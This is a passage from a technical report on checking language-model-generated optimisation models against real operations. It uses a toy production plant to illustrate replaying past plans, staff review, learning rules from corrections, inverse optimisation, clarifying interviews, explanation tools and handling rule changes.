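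Each of Rybin's requests came with a file that contained the objective and the constraints, so the agent did not have to formulate the model. MIPLIB-NL draws on the same library but gives only a description in words, so it also tests formulation. The best score there was about four in ten, though by older language models. An agent that finds the best plan for any file it receives will also find the best plan for a file that omits the contract.

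Li and colleagues argue in *ORAgentBench* that most tests either separate modelling from solving or start from a problem that somebody has already tidied up, and that few begin with a company's own files. Rapid progress on the separate parts is therefore weak evidence of progress on the whole job.

Faster solving helps with checking. If an agent needs half an hour for a problem that previously couldn't be solved in practice, twenty probes take ten hours, or much less if they run in parallel. Better proofs narrow the gap between the best plan found and the upper limit, which makes smaller errors detectable. A clumsy formulation also matters less, because the agent can design a special algorithm for it.

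Copying errors are the easiest cause to remove, because a program can read the numbers from a file without making any. Reliance on textbook forms should also weaken. Chen and colleagues tested language models that are now a year old, and repeating their experiment with current ones would show how much of the effect remains. Stronger language models should get better at combining columns, reading diagrams and including the constraint that tanks can't overflow, because all the information they need is in the files or is common knowledge.

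Some errors in data come from missing information. If a table has columns called "hours" and "net hours", and nobody recorded whether "hours" includes maintenance, a stronger language model can only make a better guess. The same is true if a diagram still shows a pipe that the company removed last year.

Slack constraints will remain a problem for checking, because whether a constraint is slack depends on the company's data. Better language models will make fewer mistakes, but when one omits a constraint that is slack on the current data, checking the current plan will still not reveal the omission.

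Progress in modelling helps least with local rules. No language model can work out from a description of capacities and profits that the lorry doesn't come on Fridays. It can ask good questions, or find in past plans that the plant has never delivered on a Friday, but the information has to come from the people who run the plant or from their records.

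## Checking the model with the people and records behind the decision

Suppose the plant keeps a log of what it made each day and how many hours it had. The log is evidence about the real rules, because any plan the plant carried out must have been possible, whatever the description says. The staff also know things the log doesn't record, and they can often tell at a glance that a new plan won't work. *Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (Da Ros, Di Gaspero and colleagues, 2025) treats comparing the model with the real situation as a separate step from checking that the code matches the formulas.

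### Replaying past plans

A modeller can replay a past plan by loading that day's data into the generated model, fixing the variables at the quantities in the log and running the solver. Suppose the plant made three housings and four brackets on an ordinary day. If the solver finds the model infeasible with those quantities, the model contains a constraint that the language model invented or misread, and an irreducible infeasible set shows which constraints to check. The log doesn't need a value for every variable, because the solver can fill in those that exist only in the model, such as a yes-or-no variable for whether a machine is on.

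Replay also checks the objective. At the usual profits, the plan (3, 4) earns $720, which should match the accounts for that day. A model with the two profits swapped gives $750.

The table shows what happens when the modeller replays two past plans, (3, 4) and (2, 6), and then shows the staff the model's recommended plan.

| Error in the model | Past plans the model forbids | Recommended plan | Objection from the staff |
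|---|---|---|---|
| "At least one" turned into "exactly one" | (3, 4) and (2, 6) | (1, 7) | None |
| Seven inspection hours instead of eight | (2, 6) | (3, 4) | None |
| Inspection limit left out | None | (1, 8) | Needs nine inspection hours |
| Machining limit left out | None | (8, 0) | Needs sixteen machining hours |
| Contract left out | None | (2, 6) | None |

Replaying past plans through the model finds constraints that are too tight but not constraints that are missing, because a plan that obeyed all the real rules also satisfies a model with fewer rules.

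A correct model can conflict with the log. If the plant made (3, 5) on a day with an hour of overtime that nobody logged, the model will rightly reject that plan. The same happens if the staff skipped an inspection to finish an order. A single conflict is a reason to ask whoever ran the shift what happened, but the same conflict every week is strong evidence against the model.

The log can also suggest rules that nobody wrote down. If a year's log shows no Friday deliveries, there is probably a reason. But a gap doesn't show whether a plan was impossible or just unattractive. The plant has never made eight brackets in a day because it can't, but it may never have made five housings because that earns less.

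### Showing new plans to the people who would carry them out

A missing constraint shows up when the model produces a new plan. Without the inspection limit, the model recommends one housing and eight brackets, which an inspector will see is nine hours' work for an eight-hour shift. Wasserkrug, Boussioux and colleagues (2024), in *From Large Language Models and Optimization to Decision Optimization CoPilot*, argue that decision-makers without training in optimisation can't be expected to validate a model. Those decision-makers can still judge a plan, especially if the report lists the hours it needs.

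A contract missing from the model doesn't change today's plan, so the modeller has to generate other plans to reveal the omission. One way is to replace the objective and find the extremes the model allows. If the modeller maximises the number of brackets, the model without the contract returns (0, 8), and the manager will ask what happened to the customer's housing. A large model has too many extremes to show, so the modeller should choose ones that people have opinions about, such as the longest shift or the emptiest lorry.

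Seeing a concrete plan also prompts people to raise wishes they had not thought to mention. In the school-scheduling experiments of Drossman and colleagues, a simulated stakeholder might ask for a later start and object to crowding only after seeing a timetable in which too many pupils started together. Telling the simulated stakeholders to share everything in their single message raised the success rate to 26.3%, compared with 65.1% for conversations. Conversations succeeded less often with stakeholders who spoke vaguely (56.9%) than with those who gave targets and figures (73.4%).

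Drossman and colleagues recount that Boston's attempt to set school start times by optimisation failed because the people affected felt excluded. In San Francisco, researchers gave principals, parents and transport staff interactive spreadsheets for exploring timetables and their trade-offs. Neither project used language models.

### Learning rules from corrections

Planners often correct a plan without explaining why. *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling* (Abdellaoui, Boufous and colleagues, 2026) reports that planners of log lorries for a Canadian forestry company rarely carry out the solver's plan unchanged. Some changes reflect unwritten rules that the planners apply every time. Others respond to a temporary problem, such as a closed road or a broken lorry, and a model that treated those changes as rules would be wrong once the problem was fixed.

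One correction rarely identifies the rule behind it. Suppose the model without the inspection limit recommends (1, 8), and the planner changes it to (2, 6). Any of three constraints would make (2, 6) the best plan:

- at most eight units a day (the real rule)
- at most six brackets a day
- at least two housings a day

On a day with twelve machining hours, the best plans under these rules would be (4, 4), (3, 6) and (2, 8), so the planner's choice that day would show which rule fits, though asking the planner would be quicker.

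*TACIT* (Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for the rule automatically, using two methods. In the first, a program searches for a simple inequality that every corrected plan satisfies and many of the rejected plans break. For the plant, it might find 0.99x + 1.01y ≤ 8.1, which a language model would tidy into x + y ≤ 8 and recognise as the inspection limit. In the second, the language model proposes the form of a missing rule with the numbers left blank, and the program works them out from the corrections. The second method can add new variables, while the first can only use existing ones.

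The test used 38 faulty models, with 128 past cases for each. A repair counted as successful only if its plans were feasible and within 1% of the best value on all 256 new cases. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the system repaired 78.9% of the models in at least one of five runs, compared with 60.5% for the language model alone. In an average run, the system repaired 64.2% and the language model alone repaired 46.8%. The averages are closer to what a company could expect, because it wouldn't know which of its five runs had succeeded. It could, however, hold back some corrections to help it choose among the runs.

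The corrections in this test came from a hidden correct model, which always supplied its best plan. When Bouscary and colleagues allowed corrections that were up to 5% worse than the best plan, the repair rate fell by 4.8 percentage points. Corrections from real planners may be even less helpful. Abdellaoui and colleagues note that planners make them under time pressure and without seeing the whole problem, so the corrections can be inefficient and vary from one planner to another.

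For the lorries, Abdellaoui and colleagues trained three predictors on past plans, instead of writing out the missing rules, to estimate whether planners would use a given vehicle on a given route and day. They then added a penalty to the objective for departing from the prediction, and report that this reduced the daily work of adjusting plans. However, nobody can read the rule and say whether it is still true. In the tests by Bouscary and colleagues, two earlier methods of this kind never recovered a correct model. Planners may accept the resulting plans anyway, but a mistaken habit in the past plans is harder to spot inside a predictor than in a written rule such as "at least two housings a day".

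### Inferring the aim from past choices

Past plans can also expose a wrong objective. As an earlier section showed, (2, 6) is the best plan as long as a housing earns between one and two times as much as a bracket, and here they earn $120 and $90. If the log lists (5, 0) every day, the plant has been giving up $180 a day according to the model. Either the managers want something that the objective leaves out, or they have been choosing badly.

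Inverse optimisation makes this reasoning systematic by starting from plans and looking for an objective that would make them best. *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (2015) studies the case where the observer knows the constraints but not the objective. In a linear program, a plan is best exactly when the objective is a sum of the plan's binding constraints, each multiplied by a nonnegative number. The proof that no plan earns more than $780 used the same construction.

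At (5, 0) the binding constraints are the machining limit, 2x + y ≤ 10, and the rule that brackets can't be negative, −y ≤ 0. With multipliers u and v, this gives:

```
profit per housing = 2u
profit per bracket = u − v        (u ≥ 0, v ≥ 0)
```

So (5, 0) is best only if a bracket earns at most half as much as a housing. Many pairs of profits satisfy this, and a modeller can choose the pair with the smallest total change from the recorded profits. That pair keeps the housing at $120 and cuts the bracket to $60, which suggests that each bracket costs the plant at least $30 that isn't in the accounts. Records from more days narrow the estimate. If the plant switched to (2, 6) when the recorded profit on a bracket rose to $110, the hidden cost is at most $50.

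A hidden cost is only one explanation. The plant may lack staff who can make brackets, which would be a constraint missing from the model, or the manager may prefer to keep making what he has always made. *Inverse Optimization* (2021), a survey, lists uses in transport, healthcare and power systems, where the goal is a model that best reproduces the decisions people made. A company that wants to make better decisions than before has a different goal, and a model fitted to poor decisions will repeat them. The safest use of the $30 figure is as a reason to ask the manager whether brackets cost him something that isn't in the accounts.

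The basic method is also very sensitive to small planning mistakes. If the plant made (3, 3) one day, with one machine hour and two bench hours to spare and two housings more than the contract requires, no constraint was binding, so the plan is optimal only if both products earn nothing. Researchers therefore relax the assumption that people always choose the best plan, for instance by minimising the average squared distance between predicted and actual decisions.

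### Asking before modelling

Learning about a rule before writing the model takes less work than learning about it after a planner has rejected the result. *ORPilot* (2026) describes an assistant that interviews the user before writing any formulas. The assistant asks at most one question at a time and ends with a summary of the objective, variables, constraints and data for the user to correct.

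Knowing what to ask and when to stop is difficult. Ge and colleagues tested language models by hiding facts from them and letting them question a simulated user. Every general language model recovered all the important missing facts in fewer than 60% of its runs. The researchers then built a system that keeps a list of open questions about the objective, the scope of the decision, the constraints, time limits, links between items, and which rules are firm. When it offered multiple-choice answers, it recovered all the important facts in 67.5% of runs, compared with 50.6% for a simpler method. It also asked about ten questions per problem instead of two or three. With free-form questions it did worse, and it stopped too early in 40.6% of runs.

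Multiple-choice questions need to let people give an answer that isn't listed. With the simpler method, none of the suggested answers was right in 132 of 1,129 cases. An assistant might ask a manager whether the plant's contract is for exactly one, at least one or at most one housing a day, when the contract is really for five every Monday.

Sometimes the description contains a wrong fact instead of a gap. In *The First Step of Decision Making*, She, Lu and colleagues (2026) put errors into 414 test descriptions and worded many of the errors vaguely, as an unsure person would. For the plant, this could be "about seven hours of inspection". If the text also gives the benches' opening hours, the assistant can correct the number itself. Otherwise it has to ask the user. Their checker, which used GPT-5.5, had to decide which case applied. It wrongly accepted 37 of the 323 descriptions that needed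 the user's answer, and asked unnecessary questions about 34 of the other 91.

Accuracy rose from 47.1% to 73.2% when the system could ask the user questions. The researchers combined saved results from separate stages to get this figure, and a program with the answers in its records played the user, so the gain with real managers could be smaller. They also found that adding an answer can damage the rest of the description. Without an instruction to preserve everything else, the system recovered 99.4% of the missing facts but got only 84.0% of the descriptions entirely right, compared with an average of 92.9% with the instruction. The 84.0% comes from a single run and results varied between runs, but the user can easily guard against the risk by rereading the whole summary, including the contract, after correcting the inspection hours.

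Some assistants ask only about numbers. *SAILOR* (2026) formally assumes that the description already fixes the structure of the problem and lacks only values. Such a system could learn that the plant has eight inspection hours, but it could not discover an inspection limit that the description never mentions.

### Explaining a finished model

Once a model exists, an assistant can explain it to people who don't read formulas. *OptiChat* describes a system that takes an optimisation model written in Python by an expert, describes each part in plain language and then answers questions. Its developers sort the questions into five types, shown here for the plant:

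| Type of question | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | How many machining hours do we have? | Ten |
| Sensitivity | Would more inspection time help? | Yes, an extra hour is worth $60 |
| What if | What if we had only six inspection hours? | Four housings and two brackets, worth $660 |
| Why not | Why not make at least three housings? | The best such plan earns $60 less |
| Diagnosing | Why can't we fulfil a contract for six housings? | It needs two more machining hours |

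For "why not" questions, the language model writes a constraint that forces the user's alternative and solves the optimisation model again. For the other types of question, it calls ready-made functions. Without them, accuracy on sensitivity questions fell from 94.4% to zero.

The developers tested the system on 172 questions about 24 models, some with thousands of variables. With OpenAI's o3, it answered 88.9% of all the questions correctly, but only 78.4% of the "why not" questions. It described a model in under a minute, while experts said they needed 18 to 40 minutes. The 29 people who wrote the questions and assessed the descriptions were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers with at least a year's experience in optimisation, so the study shows little about how well a plant manager would do with the system.

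OptiChat also assumes the model is correct. Suppose the inspection limit is missing and the manager asks why the plant shouldn't stay with two housings and six brackets. OptiChat would answer that this plan earns $60 a day less than (1, 8), which follows from the model but is wrong for the plant. In one of the developers' examples, managers want to build fewer than two recovery centres for used goods, and OptiChat shows that no feasible plan has fewer. Its explanation would be just as persuasive if the language model had invented the constraint that rules out fewer centres.

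A manager can use the same questions to test the model instead of accepting its advice. He can ask for something he knows is impossible, such as one housing and eight brackets, and see whether the answer gives the right reason. He can also check the plain-language list of constraints for missing rules, though these are hard to notice.

### Whether non-experts notice a wrong model

Studies with people give only indirect evidence. *Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models* (2023) tested OptiChat's predecessor with people with and without experience of troubleshooting optimisation models. Both groups had high success rates, which is encouraging, but they were repairing models that the solver had already reported as infeasible. Silent failures are harder to find because the user gets no warning.

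Trust makes this worse. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes studies of AI assistance in three tasks outside optimisation, with 20 or 30 participants each. The more people trusted the assistant, the more often they accepted its answers, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.95. People who rated their trust at nine or ten over-relied on the assistant most, while those who rated it below five rejected too much good advice. If the plant model omits the contract, the manager may therefore trust it most when the profit on housings falls and the model recommends (0, 8).

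A company can measure how careful its reviewers are by occasionally slipping a plan it knows to be bad into the daily review and counting how often someone rejects it, just as mutants measure how well tests work.

### Running beside the old process

Before relying on a generated model, the plant can run it for a while alongside its usual planning. Each day, the modeller solves the model with the same data the staff use and compares the two plans. If the staff's plan violates a constraint in the model, that constraint may be invented. If another plan earns more according to the model, the staff can explain what is wrong with that plan or try it.

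The trial has to last long enough for the data to vary. A contract missing from the model changes the plan only when a housing earns less than a bracket. If this happens on one day in fifty, and the days are independent, a trial of thirty working days has a 55% chance of including no such day. A trial of 150 days still has a 5% chance. It is faster to solve the model on several years of old data and show the staff the days on which its plan differs most from theirs.

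After the trial, the plant can limit which plans it uses without a person's approval. A separate program could add up each plan's hours and release the plan only if it stays within the limits and resembles plans in the log. Since the plant has always made at least one housing and never more than seven brackets, both (0, 8) and (1, 8) would go to the manager. Some good new plans would go to him too, which does little harm if he reads them properly.

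The San Francisco timetables and the forestry company's lorries are real cases, but people wrote the optimisation models. These cases are good evidence that user feedback improves a model, but weak evidence about how well a language model's formulation would work in daily use.

### When a rule changes

Companies change their rules, so a model that was faithful in January may be wrong by June. In *EvoOpt-LLM*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to add new business rules, such as set-up times, staffing limits and minimum batches, to an existing optimisation model. The language model adds variables and constraints but leaves the original objective and constraints unchanged, which protects the old rules from accidental deletion.

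This safeguard rules out many ordinary changes. If the customer cancels the plant's contract, adding x ≥ 0 has no effect while x ≥ 1 remains in the model. If the plant gains the option of renting a second machine for $250 a day, the objective has to include that cost. Without it, the solver returns a plan to make eight housings for a profit of $960. After the rent, the profit is $710, which is less than the plant earns without renting.

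There is little evidence that the insertions are correct. The paper by He and colleagues illustrates them with one example from before training and one from after. When the same small language model wrote whole optimisation models from descriptions, only 26.4% of them gave the right solution.

Even the formulas for set-up time, as the paper prints them, contain an error. In each period t, y is 1 if the machine is producing, s is 1 if the staff are setting it up, and z is 1 if production starts:

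```
y[t] + s[t] ≤ 1                       (never both at once)
z[t] ≥ y[t] − y[t−1]                  (detects a start)
s[t] + s[t+1] + s[t+2] ≥ 3z[t]        (three periods of set-up)
```

If an idle machine starts producing in period 5, z[5] is 1, so the last constraint requires set-up in periods 5, 6 and 7. But the first constraint forbids set-up in period 5, because the machine is already producing. An idle machine can therefore never start. The set-up should come in periods 2, 3 and 4. If other machines are already running, the solver can leave the idle one off and return an optimal plan without any sign of the error. Replaying any past day on which the staff set up a machine and then started it would expose the error.

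After every change, the plant should therefore repeat its replay, plan reviews and other tests, as well as testing the new rule. It also needs to record when each rule began. If the contract rises to two housings a day in March, the model should forbid (1, 7) from then on. But a February day on which the plant made (1, 7) is still valid evidence if the modeller replays it with February's contract.
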